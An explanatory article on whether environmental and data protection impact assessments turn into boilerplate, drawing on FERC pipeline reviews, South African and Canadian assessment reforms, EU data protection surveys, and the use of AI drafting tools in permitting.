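| low | 1 | ln(4 ÷ 1) = 1.39 |
| high | 1 | ln(4 ÷ 1) = 1.39 |

"Landslide" counts for nothing because every assessment contains it. The program then treats each assessment's list of weights as an arrow pointing in some direction and calculates the cosine of the angle between two arrows. The result is 1 if the weights are in the same proportions and 0 if the documents share no words that carry weight. To calculate it, you multiply the two weights for each word, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both arrows. The arrows for A and B are equally long, so:

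similarity of A and B = (0.69² + 0.69²) ÷ (0.69² + 0.69² + 1.39²) = 0.33

A and C have only "landslide" in common, so their similarity is 0.

Now suppose that A and B both include the same additional paragraph on erosion control, containing ten more words that appear in no other assessment. The similarity of A and B rises to 0.75. One route is still low-risk and the other high-risk, but the word that matters most to somebody living below the slope is now a much smaller part of the text. A high score shows that two texts are alike overall, but not whether the important words differ. The score also ignores word order, although long passages with nearly the same words usually have nearly the same sentences.

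### What the scores show

The median similarity between two assessments was 0.19 among pipelines that crossed no high-risk ground, 0.25 among those that crossed some, and 0.36 among those that crossed the most.

The increase is partly to the agency's credit. Two routes across dangerous hillsides have similar problems, so their assessments should have more in common. FERC's writers also gave landslides more sentences where the risk was higher. This follows the spirit of the old federal regulations, reprinted in *NEPA*, under which agencies were to discuss effects "in proportion to their significance".

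But longer passages also have more chances to overlap, which raises the score whatever the writers intended. The four riskiest pipelines all won approval in 2016 and 2017, during a building boom in the Appalachian Mountains, so their assessments may be alike because they cover the same region and date from about the same time. The most dangerous routes arguably deserved the most individual descriptions.

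To allow for some of this, Hileman and colleagues built a statistical model that predicted each pair's similarity from the pipelines' locations, their landslide risk and the number of sentences. About 7% of pairs were more alike than the model's range for them allowed, but the range was an 86% interval. If the other 14% of the probability is split evenly above and below the range, about 7% of pairs should land above it by chance.

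The pattern among the surprising pairs is better evidence. Many of them involved about a dozen pipelines that FERC approved between 2006 and 2010, mostly in states along the Gulf of Mexico. These pipelines differed considerably in length and landslide risk, yet the text for several of them was very similar to the text for seven to ten others in the cluster. The surprising pairs would be unlikely to cluster like this by chance, but would if the statements shared a template.

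The researchers also subtracted each pair's similarity in risk from its similarity in text. A score near 1 would mean that two texts described very different risks in almost the same words. Thirteen of the 946 pairs scored between 0.41 and 0.7, and none scored higher. That is a small share, but Hileman and colleagues point out that high scores are bound to be rare in a large collection, because one text can't closely resemble two others that differ from each other.

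### What the writers changed and what they left alone

The passages themselves are more informative than the scores. Three of the pairs that Hileman and colleagues quote show how differently reuse can work:

| Pipelines | Miles of high-risk ground | What the assessments share | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf Crossing and Midcontinent Express | 28 and 85 | An explanation of why slopes fail | Minor wording |
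| Constitution and Mountain Valley | 0 and about 225 | Sentences reporting how prone the ground is to landslides | The mileage and the level of risk |
| ETC Tiger and Midcontinent Express | 0 and 85 | The precautions the company will take | Little but the company's name |

The Gulf Crossing and Midcontinent Express assessments contain the same explanation of what makes slopes fail, including steepness, rainfall and the weight of construction equipment. This reuse is harmless because slopes fail for the same reasons on both routes.

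The Constitution and Mountain Valley passages both begin "Several locations were identified as having". The Constitution passage then lists about 25 miles in Pennsylvania and 15 in New York with "a moderate to low susceptibility to landslides", and low susceptibility along the rest of the New York route. The Mountain Valley passage uses nearly the same sentences to list 152 miles in West Virginia and 51 in Virginia with both a high incidence of landslides and a high susceptibility to them.

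In the Mountain Valley passage, the writers changed the level of risk as well as the mileage, so a careful reader would learn that the route was dangerous. But the assessment doesn't compare the project with others, so a landowner would have had to read several more assessments to learn that Mountain Valley crossed more high-risk ground than any other pipeline in the sample. In 2018 a slope on the route gave way and closed a public road in Virginia. The next year the company asked for emergency permission to deal with a slide that had left a house below it unsafe to live in, and inspectors later found a site where moving earth had shifted the pipe in at least three places.

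The precautions shared by ETC Tiger and Midcontinent Express come closest to boilerplate. Both companies promised the same runoff controls and the same special technique for working on side slopes, as did several others whose pipelines FERC approved around the country between 2006 and 2010. The precautions may well be good ones, but someone living near the Midcontinent Express route could easily mistake them for a response to its 85 miles of high-risk ground, even though a company with no such ground had made the same promises.

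Standard wording can help a reader who recognises it. *let boilerplate be boilerplate*, a newsletter essay, argues that such wording partly serves to show that the writer is not attempting an original thought, so readers can check it once and then skim. This works for a FERC official who has read twenty pipeline assessments, but not for a farmer reading one for the first time because the pipeline will cross the farm.

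The two studies are therefore compatible. The cluster of Gulf pipelines fits the findings of Scott and colleagues, since it consists of similar projects from one agency. They found that reuse usually has a sensible explanation, but this doesn't guarantee that the reused words fit the danger at each site. Reuse does no harm unless the writers change only the numbers, without adapting the explanation and the precautions to the risk, and leave the reader to work out what the numbers mean. Hileman and colleagues suggest a standard way of comparing each project's risks with those of similar projects, which would provide the missing context while keeping the benefits of a template.

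All 46 pipelines came from FERC's list of approved projects, so their certification, which the researchers find noteworthy, doesn't show how often FERC approves applications. The researchers also report a more useful figure, that FERC had rejected only two gas pipeline applications since 1999, or about 0.4%, and neither because of social or environmental risk. This fits the suspicion that the assessments are a formality, but also the possibility, which the researchers raise, that companies and officials drop the worst projects before an assessment starts.

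### Is a broad threshold to blame?

A near-universal threshold cannot explain this copying, because at most about 1% of federal actions need an EIS. Even in the energy sector, agencies exclude 91% of actions from detailed review, according to *NEPA by the Numbers* (2026) by the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group. Most agencies also produce few EISs. The 1,015 statements in the larger study average about six per agency per year, although each one takes a great deal of work.

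Overload seems a doubtful explanation even for people who work only on large pipelines. The threshold does look nearly universal to them, because 83% of those projects (38 of 46) met it, rather than 1%. But the 46 projects were spread over 23 years, an average of two a year. Writers also recycled the same text whether or not a project met the threshold. ETC Tiger, one of the eight that needed only the shorter assessment, shares its precautions almost word for word with Midcontinent Express.

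Neither study compared periods in which different shares of projects needed an EIS, so neither shows that a broader threshold would be harmless. The larger study gives some reason to expect more copying, because people reuse text when the same authors and firms work on similar projects, and a broader threshold would give them more similar projects.

Mutual fund filings are at the other extreme. Every American fund that sells shares to the public has to describe its strategy and risks. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why We Need Mutual Fund Boilerplate* reports that roughly 80% of the language in those sections stayed the same from one year to the next, based on more than 23,000 filings from 2011 to 2022. The researchers behind the figure don't think the system is failing. A fund that still buys the same shares has little reason to change its description each year, but a new pipeline crosses new ground,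 so 80% would be much more worrying in an EIS.

People copy text for different reasons, even where everyone has to file. *Beyond Boilerplate*, a study of the documents that companies publish before first selling shares, found that some standard language is meaningless, some saves effort, and some lets a company be deliberately vague. Narrowing a threshold would not stop writers from using standard language to be vague on purpose.

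### What AI drafting changes

AI tools make old assessments much easier to find and reuse. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, is developing a set of these tools, called PermitAI, for federal agencies. They draw on a public collection, *NEPATEC v2.0* (Munikoti, Nally and colleagues, 2025), which has about 120,000 documents from 60,000 projects and more than 60 agencies. The previous version covered fewer than 3,000 projects.

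The Environmental Policy Innovation Center's *NEPATEC2.0* describes one tool that searches the collection and another that answers questions about it. PermitAI can also draft sections of a review, according to *AI Is Entering Federal Permitting* by the Northern Alaska Environmental Center, which welcomes the search tools but wants stronger public oversight.

The Environmental Policy Innovation Center suggests that AI could list possible precautions for energy projects that affect a particular species. This would save a biologist days of reading. It could also produce many more cases like ETC Tiger and Midcontinent Express, in which people copy a reasonable precaution from one document to the next without asking whether the site needs something else.

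The same collection could help with the problem that Hileman and colleagues identified. Comparing a new pipeline with every earlier one used to mean finding and reading dozens of long documents. With a program that can search them all, the writer could learn in minutes that a route crosses more landslide-prone ground than any earlier one. Whether writers make this comparison depends on whether agencies ask for it or only for a faster draft.

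Tests of these abilities have moved from reading to writing. *Benchmarking LLMs for Environmental Review and Permitting* (2024) tested how well language models answered questions that GPT-4 and NEPA experts had prepared about EISs. By June 2026, PNNL and OpenAI were testing AI coding agents on drafting tasks in the DraftNEPABench benchmark. PNNL's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026) reports that the agents can extract information from several documents and refine a draft repeatedly, much as a human analyst would.

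A polished draft can still be generic. To test for boilerplate, an evaluator could give an agent two sets of site data that differ only in landslide risk and see which sentences change. If only the mileage changes, the agent's writing has the same weakness as the pipeline assessments.

AI drafting will also make boilerplate harder to measure. Someone who pastes in an old paragraph reuses its words, but a language model can express the same generic content in new words every time. In the example above, rewriting "Landslide risk along the route is low" as "The alignment has little landslide hazard" would leave the two sentences with no weighted words in common, so their similarity would be 0. A low score on the older measures will therefore no longer be good evidence that a passage isn't boilerplate. Researchers will increasingly need methods that detect shared meaning as well as shared words,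 such as those MacLaughlin and colleagues study.

#### Invented sources

Recycled text may be wrong for a new site, but it was originally written about a real place, whereas AI can introduce errors that were never true anywhere. The best-known cases so far come from other kinds of government document. According to PolitiFact, at least seven citations were faulty in the US health department's 2025 report *Make America Healthy Again*. Four were to papers that don't exist, and three misrepresented what the papers had found. PolitiFact considered generative AI the likely cause, while the White House blamed "formatting issues". In April 2026 South Africa withdrew a draft national policy on AI 17 days after publishing it, because it cited invented research. Rest of World reported that the responsible minister said the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations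 without checking them.

These cases don't show how often such errors occur in EISs, but errors are easy to miss in a document that may cite hundreds of studies on subjects from groundwater to bats. Agencies are going ahead with AI anyway. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum has issued an order promoting its use in permitting and other work, in which he says it has already led to "streamlined environmental reviews". *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting*, a note to clients from the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, warns that the material behind a decision may contain errors and that a project's opponents may use the agency's reliance on AI against it. It advises businesses to make sure that agencies document and supervise what the AI does. *Using AI in NEPA Review* (Saren, 2025) describes federal pilot programmes that use AI to prepare EISs, and leaves open whether the results will stand up in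 court.

Outsiders may also have fewer chances to find mistakes before a decision. The Bureau of Land Management, the Interior Department agency whose data centre approval the appeals board suspended, has stopped inviting public comment on some draft EISs. Inviting comment had been standard for 46 years, according to Georgetown Law's *The Two Speeds of NEPA Review at Burgum’s DOI*. For those projects, the only people who check the draft may be the agency's own staff and consultants, who will be using the same tools to write it.

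## Whether assessment quality falls when more assessments are required

The studies of recycled text did not settle whether a broader threshold makes assessments worse. Researchers can test this in a country that changes its threshold. If a heavy caseload makes assessments poor, they should improve once the law stops requiring them for small projects.

South Africa moved its smaller projects to a shorter assessment in 2006, and the full assessments written afterwards scored slightly lower than the earlier ones. Canada went much further in 2012 and abolished thousands of small assessments a year, many of them poor. Both countries changed other things at the same time, so neither case reliably shows whether requiring fewer assessments affects their quality.

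### How to mark an assessment

Researchers in many countries grade environmental assessments with the Lee and Colley review package, a 1989 checklist named after its British developers. Van Heerden (2010) adapted it to South African law in *A comparative analysis of EIA report quality before and after 2006*. This version has four levels. At the lowest, the grader marks 56 specific tasks. Those marks guide the grader's judgement of 17 broader categories, which then guide the marks for four areas: the description of the project and its surroundings, the evaluation of impacts, the alternatives and precautions, and the presentation. Finally, the grader gives the whole report a single mark.

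| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Well done, with nothing important left incomplete |
| B | Satisfactory, with only minor gaps |
| C | Just satisfactory despite gaps |
| D | Just unsatisfactory, though parts are good |
| E | Unsatisfactory, with significant gaps |
| F | Very unsatisfactory, with important tasks done badly or not at all |

A report with a C or better gives officials enough information to make a decision.

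Suppose a company plans a power line across a valley where cranes spend the winter. One grading category covers predictions of the size of each impact, and its three tasks are to use suitable data, explain the method and express the result as a quantity. The report on the power line relies on a count of cranes from one afternoon (D), doesn't explain how the writers got from that count to a forecast (E), and says only that deaths will be "limited" (F). The grader might give the category an E. A report that forecast 40 to 90 deaths a year and showed good data and a sound method could get an A.

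The grader doesn't average the marks. Lee and Colley used letters instead of numbers to discourage people from adding them up. That makes sense, because a good map doesn't compensate for a missing forecast. But this method leaves a lot to judgement, especially on the border between C and D, so the usual advice is for two people to mark each report separately and then agree on the result.

A grader who reads only the document can see that it contains a forecast, but can't see whether, for example, the cranes have moved to another valley. Sandham and Bond (2015), in *EIA report quality*, also point out that such a review can't measure how much the assessment changed people's thinking or attitudes.

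### South Africa's two lists

In 1997, South Africa made environmental assessments compulsory for a list of activities. An applicant normally began with a scoping report, which is supposed to identify the questions that a full assessment will study. If officials thought the scoping report contained enough information, they could decide on the project without requiring a full assessment.

Applicants soon learned to put more into their scoping reports so they could skip the second stage, which saved time and money. Officials encouraged this. Almost 90% of applications ended with what researchers called a "beefed-up" scoping report. Many of the projects were small, and a study of Limpopo province found that officials had too few staff to review reports thoroughly.

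New rules in 2006 divided the activities into two lists. The first covered smaller, simpler projects, which needed only a basic assessment. Projects on the second needed scoping and then a full assessment.

To see what difference this made, van Heerden marked 11 full reports from the old system and 15 from the new one, all from the archives of the national environment department in Pretoria. The number of satisfactory reports in each group was:

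| Part of the report | 1997 rules (11 reports) | 2006 rules (15 reports) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole report | 10 (91%) | 12 (80%) |
| Description of the project and its surroundings | 10 (91%) | 12 (80%) |
| Evaluation of impacts | 4 (36%) | 5 (33%) |
| Alternatives and precautions | 6 (55%) | 8 (53%) |
| Presentation | 11 (100%) | 15 (100%) |

No report got an A overall. Two of the older reports and one of the newer ones got a B, and nearly all the rest got a C. Marks for some parts of the reports changed more than the overall grades. Site descriptions were satisfactory in 9 of the 11 older reports and 8 of the 15 newer ones, while satisfactory descriptions of waste rose from 1 of 11 to 8 of 15. *Does enhanced regulation improve EIA report quality?* (2012), a journal article that appears to draw on the same marks, describes the overall result as a slight decrease in quality.

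Even "slight" may overstate the difference, which could easily be due to chance. Only four of the 26 reports were unsatisfactory, one from the old system and three from the new. If those four failures were distributed at random among the reports, the old system would have one or none of them about 43% of the time.

The marks for evaluating impacts are more worrying than the small drop. Ten of the older reports passed overall but only four passed in this area, so at least six passed overall without evaluating impacts satisfactorily, as did at least seven of the newer ones. All 26 reports failed in the category that covers the size of impacts. Officials under both systems therefore decided whether to approve power lines and airport projects with little idea of how large the effects would be.

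#### What else changed in 2006

The new rules sorted projects into two lists and set out the required contents of a full report under 17 headings, up from three in the old rules. They also gave officials deadlines, including 60 to 105 days to review a complex report. Officials could send an inadequate report back for correction, but a deadline may have made them less willing to do so.

The projects were different too. Three of the 11 older reports and eight of the 15 newer ones were for projects by Eskom, the state electricity company. Four of the older reports, but only one of the newer ones, concerned sensitive areas such as national parks. The newer group also included some of the first reports written under the new rules, when consultants and officials were still getting used to them.

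The marking was also less careful than the package recommends. Two people marked a pair of reports as a trial and agreed on the overall marks, then one person marked the full sample. That person almost certainly noticed which rules each report followed.

A more basic problem is that the threshold may hardly have moved. Under the old rules, most small projects had already avoided a full assessment by submitting an expanded scoping report. According to van Heerden, the basic assessment essentially made this practice official. By 2010 the government was revising its lists again because applications for insignificant activities were still overburdening the system. The people who wrote and reviewed full assessments may therefore have had no more time for each one after 2006 than before.

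So the South African result counts against the idea that two separate lists alone will improve full assessments. It is weak evidence about what would happen if officials actually had fewer cases. The journal article concludes that good practice needs flexibility more than it needs detailed regulation. This may be right, but the deadlines, differences between the projects or chance could also explain such a small drop.

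### Repetition as practice

Later reports from South Africa's national parks suggest the opposite. Huysamen (2019), in *EIA report quality in protected areas in South Africa*, used van Heerden's version of the checklist to mark 24 reports on projects in the parks. Overall, 92% were satisfactory, and quality was higher in reports written under the 2014 and 2017 rules than in those written under the 1997 rules.

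South African National Parks manages all the parks, so the improvement is less likely to come from a change in who was applying. But the 24 reports are spread over three periods, an average of eight each, so one bad report can move a period's pass rate by about 12 percentage points. The rules also changed several times over those two decades. Huysamen suggests that better regulations and more experienced consultants both contributed, and that the parks have other advantages, including well-educated officials and visitors who care about nature. Other applicants, such as a housing developer outside a small town, may have none of these advantages.

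Research in Europe also found that reports got better over time. Van Heerden cites Barker and Wood's 1999 comparison of eight European Union countries, and similar results from a different checklist developed at Oxford Brookes University in England. Other studies from the same decade found poor reports in Spain and for forestry projects in Scotland, where weak data on existing conditions made it very hard to judge how serious the impacts would be. Still, Sandham and Bond thought the general picture abroad was good enough to contrast with the decline in South Africa.

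Practice could improve the quality of assessments. A consultant who once had to delay a project because nobody counted the birds in spring will arrange the count earlier next time. An official who has read fifty reports on quarries knows that the section on dust is often weak, and can send a bad report back before it reaches the archive where researchers would find it.

South African studies of other kinds of project hint at the same thing. Van Heerden reviewed six studies that had graded a total of 77 reports, on subjects such as mines, housing and wetlands. Most of the reports were satisfactory. The exceptions were six poor reports on releasing living organisms to control lantana, an invasive shrub. Unfamiliarity may be part of the reason, since few people can have had much practice at writing such reports, but it can't be the whole explanation, because reports on explosives factories,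 which are also uncommon, were generally satisfactory.

None of these studies separates the effect of practice from other changes over ten or twenty years, such as stricter courts, better data and more consultants. Improvement over time also doesn't show that a heavy caseload is harmless, because the extra practice comes with less time for each assessment.

A consultant who writes forty assessments a year learns faster than one who writes four, but has about six working days for each assessment instead of about sixty. The busier consultant finishes ten assessments in three months rather than two and a half years, and the tenth will probably be much better than the first. The 110th is unlikely to be much better than the hundredth, and the consultant still has only six days to write it. A researcher who compared this consultant's early and late work would correctly report an improvement, even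 if every assessment was worse than it would have been with more time.

People also improve mainly at what somebody checks. In both South African samples, the descriptions and presentation scored higher than the analysis. If officials return reports for missing summaries but not for doubtful forecasts, consultants will learn to write good summaries.

### Canada's 80,000 assessments

Canada had far more repetition than South Africa, and very little checking. A law that applied from 1995 to 2012 required a federal assessment if the government was carrying out a project, paying for it, providing land for it or issuing certain permits, unless a regulation excluded the project. The law called the ordinary kind of assessment a "screening", although it was a complete assessment rather than the short first check that the word usually means. Larger projects needed a more demanding assessment called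 a comprehensive study, or a review by a panel of experts.

The threshold caught some very minor projects. Officials from the Canadian Environmental Assessment Agency told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Environment and Sustainable Development that these included car park extensions, the demolition of a building, and a maple syrup producer's plan to expand with the help of federal money (*Evidence*, 2011). The officials estimated that there could be well over 5,000 screenings a year, with a median length of about 50 days. In a sample of more than 2,200 screenings, the agency had found that 94% of the projects could do only minimal or minor harm.

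Federal departments carried out the screenings themselves, and for some it was a daily task. According to the Canadian Environmental Assessment Agency, Agriculture and Agri-Food Canada completed 539 in the year to March 2006, or more than two every working day, though departments often shared the work. It started 603 in the same year, so its backlog grew.

In 2009 Scott Vaughan, Canada's federal environment commissioner, audited the country's federal environmental assessments, about 99% of which were screenings. In half of the screening files examined, the reasoning was too weak to show how the project's effects were considered or whether anything was done to reduce them. The government did meet the law's requirements in comprehensive studies and panel reviews (Office of the Auditor General of Canada, *Long-standing problems impair environmental assessment*, 2009).

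This is the pattern you'd expect if large numbers make assessments worse. The departments also ran most comprehensive studies at the time, so they were evidently capable of doing better. But the two kinds of assessment differed in more than number. A comprehensive study had to consider other ways of carrying out the project, provide for public participation and include a plan for checking the results afterwards. For a screening, the department could decide whether to involve the public. A department might well take more care over a mine that opponents were watching than over a car park that drew no attention, even if it had only one of each to assess.

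Some of the weak files probably didn't matter, since a short file may be enough for a project like a car park. The risk lies in the 6% of projects that could do more than minor harm. At 5,000 screenings a year, that is 300 projects. If weak files were as common among them as among the rest, about 150 of them went through each year without a convincing record that anyone had considered the harm they could do.

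Hardly any assessments predicted serious harm. A House of Commons committee report quotes Rodney Northey, a lawyer for Environmental Defence Canada, who thought only one of the 30,000 assessments done by then had found a significant effect. Most of the projects were probably harmless, but if half the files were too weak to follow, a reader couldn't use them to identify the harmful ones.

#### Practice without feedback

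By the time of the audit, departments and agencies had started roughly 80,000 assessments. Vaughan told senators that the agency had never set up the quality assurance programme that the law required, and so "does not know how good the assessments have been" (Standing Senate Committee on Energy, the Environment and Natural Resources, *Evidence*, 2009).

The agency had started such a programme, which included its 2007 sample of screenings and the Canadian Environmental Assessment Agency's *Public Participation in Screenings* (2009), published a month after the audit. But the sample's best-known result was that most projects were safe, which doesn't help a department improve its analysis. The agency also responded to the audit by training officials in other departments. In 2011 it produced a method for marking screening reports, the Canadian Environmental Assessment Agency's *A framework for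 analysis of the quality of screening reports* (2011), and tried it on 15 of them, a year before Parliament abolished most screenings.

The Canadian audit shows that 14 years of repetition weren't enough to make the files good. Repetition may still have helped, since the audit covered only one point in time and the files from 1995 may have been even worse. In the South African system, by contrast, an official reviewed each full report and could demand corrections, which may be one reason so many of those reports reached a C.

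#### After the 2012 Act

The new law covered only projects on a list, plus any that the environment minister added, whereas the old rule had covered every project with a federal connection unless a regulation excluded it. Only 37 new assessments began between July 2012 and July 2014, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *2014 Fall Report of the Commissioner of the Environment and Sustainable Development* (2014). That is fewer than 20 a year, compared with more than 5,000 before.

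Unlike South Africa's reform, this one actually changed the number of assessments. But the 2014 auditors didn't grade any of the 37. The Act was still new, so they examined how the agency chose projects and involved the public and Aboriginal peoples. Their findings therefore can't show whether the assessments had improved.

A simple before-and-after comparison of average quality would be misleading. Suppose the old system produced 5,000 small assessments a year, half of them weak, and 50 large ones, all sound. Just under 50% of the total would be weak. If the government then abolished the small assessments, the weak share would fall to zero even though the large ones were no better than before.

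The people who handled large projects may also have gained little time. The agency had taken over most comprehensive studies in 2010, while the departments went on doing the screenings, so abolishing screenings relieved the departments more than the agency. The departments advise on large projects, and they may have put some of the time they saved into better advice. But governments often narrow a threshold to save money, and they may then cut staff as well as cases. In 2011 the agency's published plans showed its budget falling from $30 million to $17 million the following year, and its staff from 242 to 162, unless the government renewed some temporary funding. The new law also required the agency to finish an ordinary assessment within 12 months.

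Narrowing the threshold also made the choice of projects more important, because even an excellent assessment of a listed project doesn't help people who live near an unlisted one. The auditors found it unclear why the agency recommended some types of project and not others. For instance, the list included diamond mines and railway yards, but not wind turbines or the method of extracting oil from underground that can reach about 80% of Canada's oil sands.

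The list does make a fairer comparison possible. The government based its first version largely on the projects that had needed a comprehensive study under the old law, so many of the same kinds of mine and dam needed a demanding assessment both before and after 2012. A researcher could take a set of these assessments from each period and have two graders who didn't know the dates mark them with the Lee and Colley package. Because both sets would exclude small projects such as car parks, a rise in the marks couldn't come merely from no longer assessing those projects. The researcher would still have to separate the effect of the smaller caseload from the effects of the new deadlines and the agency's takeover in 2010.

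## What reviews of data protection impact assessments found

South Africa and Canada changed the number of assessments that people had to write. The European Union's own institutions offer another kind of test, because most of them write hardly any. Their regulator read 79 of their assessments and found that almost half did not properly assess the risks to people. If heavy caseloads turn assessments into box-ticking, these should have been fairly good.

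The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions and agencies handle personal data. These bodies follow a separate regulation instead of the GDPR, but the two have nearly the same rules on when to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and when to consult the regulator.

### The 2024 survey

*EDPS DPIA Survey 2024* (García Sánchez, 2024) presented the survey's preliminary results. The EDPS asked 72 institutions for their last two DPIAs each, or their last ten for the Commission, the Parliament and the Council's secretariat. It received 79 of a possible 168 documents. The limit on each institution kept the busiest ones from dominating the sample.

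The European Data Protection Supervisor asked institutions only for DPIAs after which they had decided not to consult it. The sample therefore leaves out the cases that institutions considered hardest and consists largely of documents that no regulator had read before.

Together the 72 institutions had done 242 DPIAs since 2018, or roughly one per institution every two years. Three had done more than 20, and 41 had done one or none. Thirty-one sent nothing because they had either never done a DPIA or done none that fitted the request.

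| What the EDPS found | DPIAs, out of 79 |
|---|---|
| Inadequate assessment of risks to people's rights and freedoms | 37 (47%) |
| Required minimum content missing on necessity and proportionality | 15 (19%) |
| Some record of the data protection officer's input | 45 (57%) |
| Record of the officer's advice on whether to consult the EDPS | 26 (33%) |
| Record of consulting representatives of the people affected | 3 (4%) |

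The 15 documents in the second row came from nine institutions and most often addressed necessity but not proportionality. Collecting data is necessary if the institution needs it for its purpose and has no less intrusive way to achieve that purpose. It is proportionate if the benefit outweighs the harm to people's rights. A company might need fingerprints to stop employees from signing in for each other, but collecting them could still be disproportionate if employees do this only twice a year.

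Other faults were harder to count. Many institutions gave each risk a number without explaining how they reached it. Some identified a risk during screening and then left it out of the DPIA. In two DPIAs, the section on dealing with risks was under a page long, and one referred to "possible measures" without naming any. García Sánchez also reports "lots of box-ticking" but gives no figure.

The EDPS published its final report in September 2025 and says it covers administrative data but not the police and criminal justice work of bodies such as Europol. The EDPS's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes progress in how institutions understand and use DPIAs, but also continuing weaknesses in the depth of risk analysis, the description of safeguards and the use of DPIAs in decisions.

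### What had changed since 2020

The EDPS ran a similar survey in early 2020, a little over a year after the rules took effect, and received 40 replies. García Sánchez compares the 242 DPIAs reported in 2024 with "only 17" in 2020, which exaggerates the growth. The 17 were finished DPIAs that institutions sent when the EDPS asked for their latest two. In the same replies, institutions gave sensitive data as a reason for a DPIA 26 times, so they must have had more than 17 finished or under way.

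The 17 documents ran from five to 55 pages and averaged just over 16. The EDPS considered five pages too few for a meaningful analysis, but warned that length is a weak guide because some institutions wrote full prose and others filled spreadsheets with fine print.

Several faults appear in both surveys, including boxes ticked without explanation and too little attention to the people whose data the institution uses. But the EDPS did not count how many of the 17 fell short, so we cannot tell whether the share of poor DPIAs rose or fell as institutions wrote more of them.

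### Box-ticking without a heavy caseload

The number of DPIAs can't be the only cause of box-ticking, because it doesn't explain box-ticking at an institution that writes one DPIA every two years. A high number may still make the problem worse, but the published results can't be used to test this because they don't compare the three institutions that had done more than 20 with the rest.

Staff can also be short of time when there are few DPIAs. Some data protection officers told the EDPS in 2020 that they held the post part-time, and one was also the agency's legal officer. Several said they ended up drafting much of the DPIA themselves, although the law gives that job to the controller. People in this position can lack the time for even one DPIA, so a narrower threshold would not help them much.

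Many institutions may instead have had too little practice at doing DPIAs. One data protection officer suggested in 2020 that doing some "when not strictly necessary" would teach managers how the process works. If inexperience was the main problem, requiring DPIAs in more cases might have improved the documents, at least at first.

#### How screening keeps the number down

The number of DPIAs is low partly because of how institutions screen their projects. In 2020 most institutions that had decided against a DPIA said their projects met at most one of the nine criteria for high risk, and one wrote that "No processes were even close". But some of the screening forms were as perfunctory as the DPIAs. One institution sent a form with every box ticked "no" and no explanation.

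Another form covered a plan to follow up on staff health during the COVID-19 pandemic. The institution would record employees' symptoms and those of people in their households, without names. It answered "yes" for sensitive data and gave an unexplained "no" for everything else. The EDPS pointed out that household members, particularly children, could well count as vulnerable people, and that symptoms might automatically bar an employee from the building, which could count as an automated decision with a significant effect. Either "yes" would have brought the total to two, the usual threshold for a DPIA.

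The EDPS found that the institution had left important considerations undocumented, but did not conclude that it was wrong to skip the DPIA. Still, if a screening form is filled in carelessly, a risky project can go unnoticed by everyone who would have read the full assessment. By 2024 only 12 institutions said they routinely screened every new use of data, and 31 had done fewer than ten screenings. The share of their data uses that meet the threshold could therefore be higher than the number of DPIAs suggests.

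### Templates built for information security

García Sánchez partly blames the templates, writing that "bad templates invariably make for bad DPIAs". Thirty-nine institutions used the EDPS's own template, and 32 used a different one or had written their own. Some templates had no place for screening results, which helps explain how risks identified at that stage disappeared. Others made it hard to record risks unrelated to information security.

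Information security is traditionally about keeping data confidential, accurate and available. Researchers have proposed three further goals for privacy, which Hansen, Runge and colleagues (2026), in *Illuminating the DPIA Blackbox*, list as unlinkability, transparency and intervenability. The difference is easier to see with an example, such as a security camera outside an office on a street where people hold protest marches:

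| Goal | Question about the camera |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Could an outsider get hold of the footage? |
| Integrity | Could somebody alter it? |
| Availability | Could it be lost when the police need it? |
| Unlinkability | Could staff match faces with other records to find out who marched? |
| Transparency | Do the marchers know about the camera? |
| Intervenability | Can a marcher have the footage deleted? |

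A well-protected camera would score well on a template that covers only the first three goals. The marchers might worry more about the other three, and some people might stay home to avoid being filmed. That harm occurs even if the system works as planned and nobody steals any footage.

In 2020 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) read a number of data protection impact assessments for cameras at institutions on possible protest routes. Almost all failed to mention that the cameras might discourage people from demonstrating, although the EDPS's guidelines on video surveillance specifically discuss freedom of assembly. Some assessed the danger to the building instead of the danger to the people on camera, and listed the demonstrators as a potential security risk.

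The mistake is understandable. Most institutions already have documents on information security, and the EDPS tells them that they can often refer to these in the security part of a DPIA. The problem arises when they go no further. Security risks such as a stolen database are also much easier to imagine. One data protection officer explained that managers find it hard to see how handling data could affect anyone's rights, and regard this as "something ethereal".

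Hiring outsiders does not seem to solve the problem. Only six of 39 institutions used consultants for any part of a DPIA in 2020. One institution complained that information security firms saw DPIAs as a chance for new business but struggled because they lacked knowledge of data protection. None of the good practices the EDPS identified in 2024 came from an outsourced DPIA. García Sánchez also warned institutions against simply copying documentation from their service providers, who write it for all their customers rather than for the people whose data one institution holds.

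Better questions can help. One template that the EDPS praised in 2020 included a question about whether an operation could make people less likely to exercise fundamental rights such as freedom of expression. Its example was an employer that reads the content of staff emails during an investigation when it could have checked only the traffic data. Someone using that template to assess a camera would find it harder to overlook the marchers.

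### How organisations rate their own work

EU institutions are unusual employers, so other organisations may not have the same problems. In March 2025, Hansen and colleagues surveyed people who had taken part in DPIAs, mostly in large organisations. They received 30 responses and discarded one because its answers contradicted each other. Almost half of the remaining 29 worked in commercial services, and the rest in public services, education or research.

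About 90% of respondents used text templates. Only two people (7%) said their organisation did a full DPIA for every process it screened. Thirteen put the share at about a quarter, seven at about half and another seven at about three-quarters. These rough figures average 48%. They exclude processes that nobody screened, but for most respondents the share is far from the near-universal threshold that critics describe. At nine organisations, however, about three-quarters or more of the screened processes went on to a full DPIA.

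When asked to name up to three main difficulties, 79% of respondents chose the complexity of the data processing and 59% chose a lack of time. Heavy caseloads probably explain some of the lack of time, but not all of it. Fourteen of the 29 organisations had done no more than four DPIAs in the previous year, so at least two of the 17 respondents who chose a lack of time worked in one of those organisations.

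The respondents were nevertheless fairly satisfied with the results. Ten described them as good and seven as very good, together 58.6% of respondents. Eleven called them acceptable, one called them poor and nobody called them very poor.

That looks much more positive than the EDPS's finding that 47% of the DPIAs it read fell short on risks to people. Part of the gap may come from people judging their own work generously, since more than a third of Hansen's respondents were data protection officers, who usually help with the DPIA. In the 2020 EDPS survey, 19 of 28 officers were similarly "very much" satisfied with their role, although several complained that they had to do too much of the drafting.

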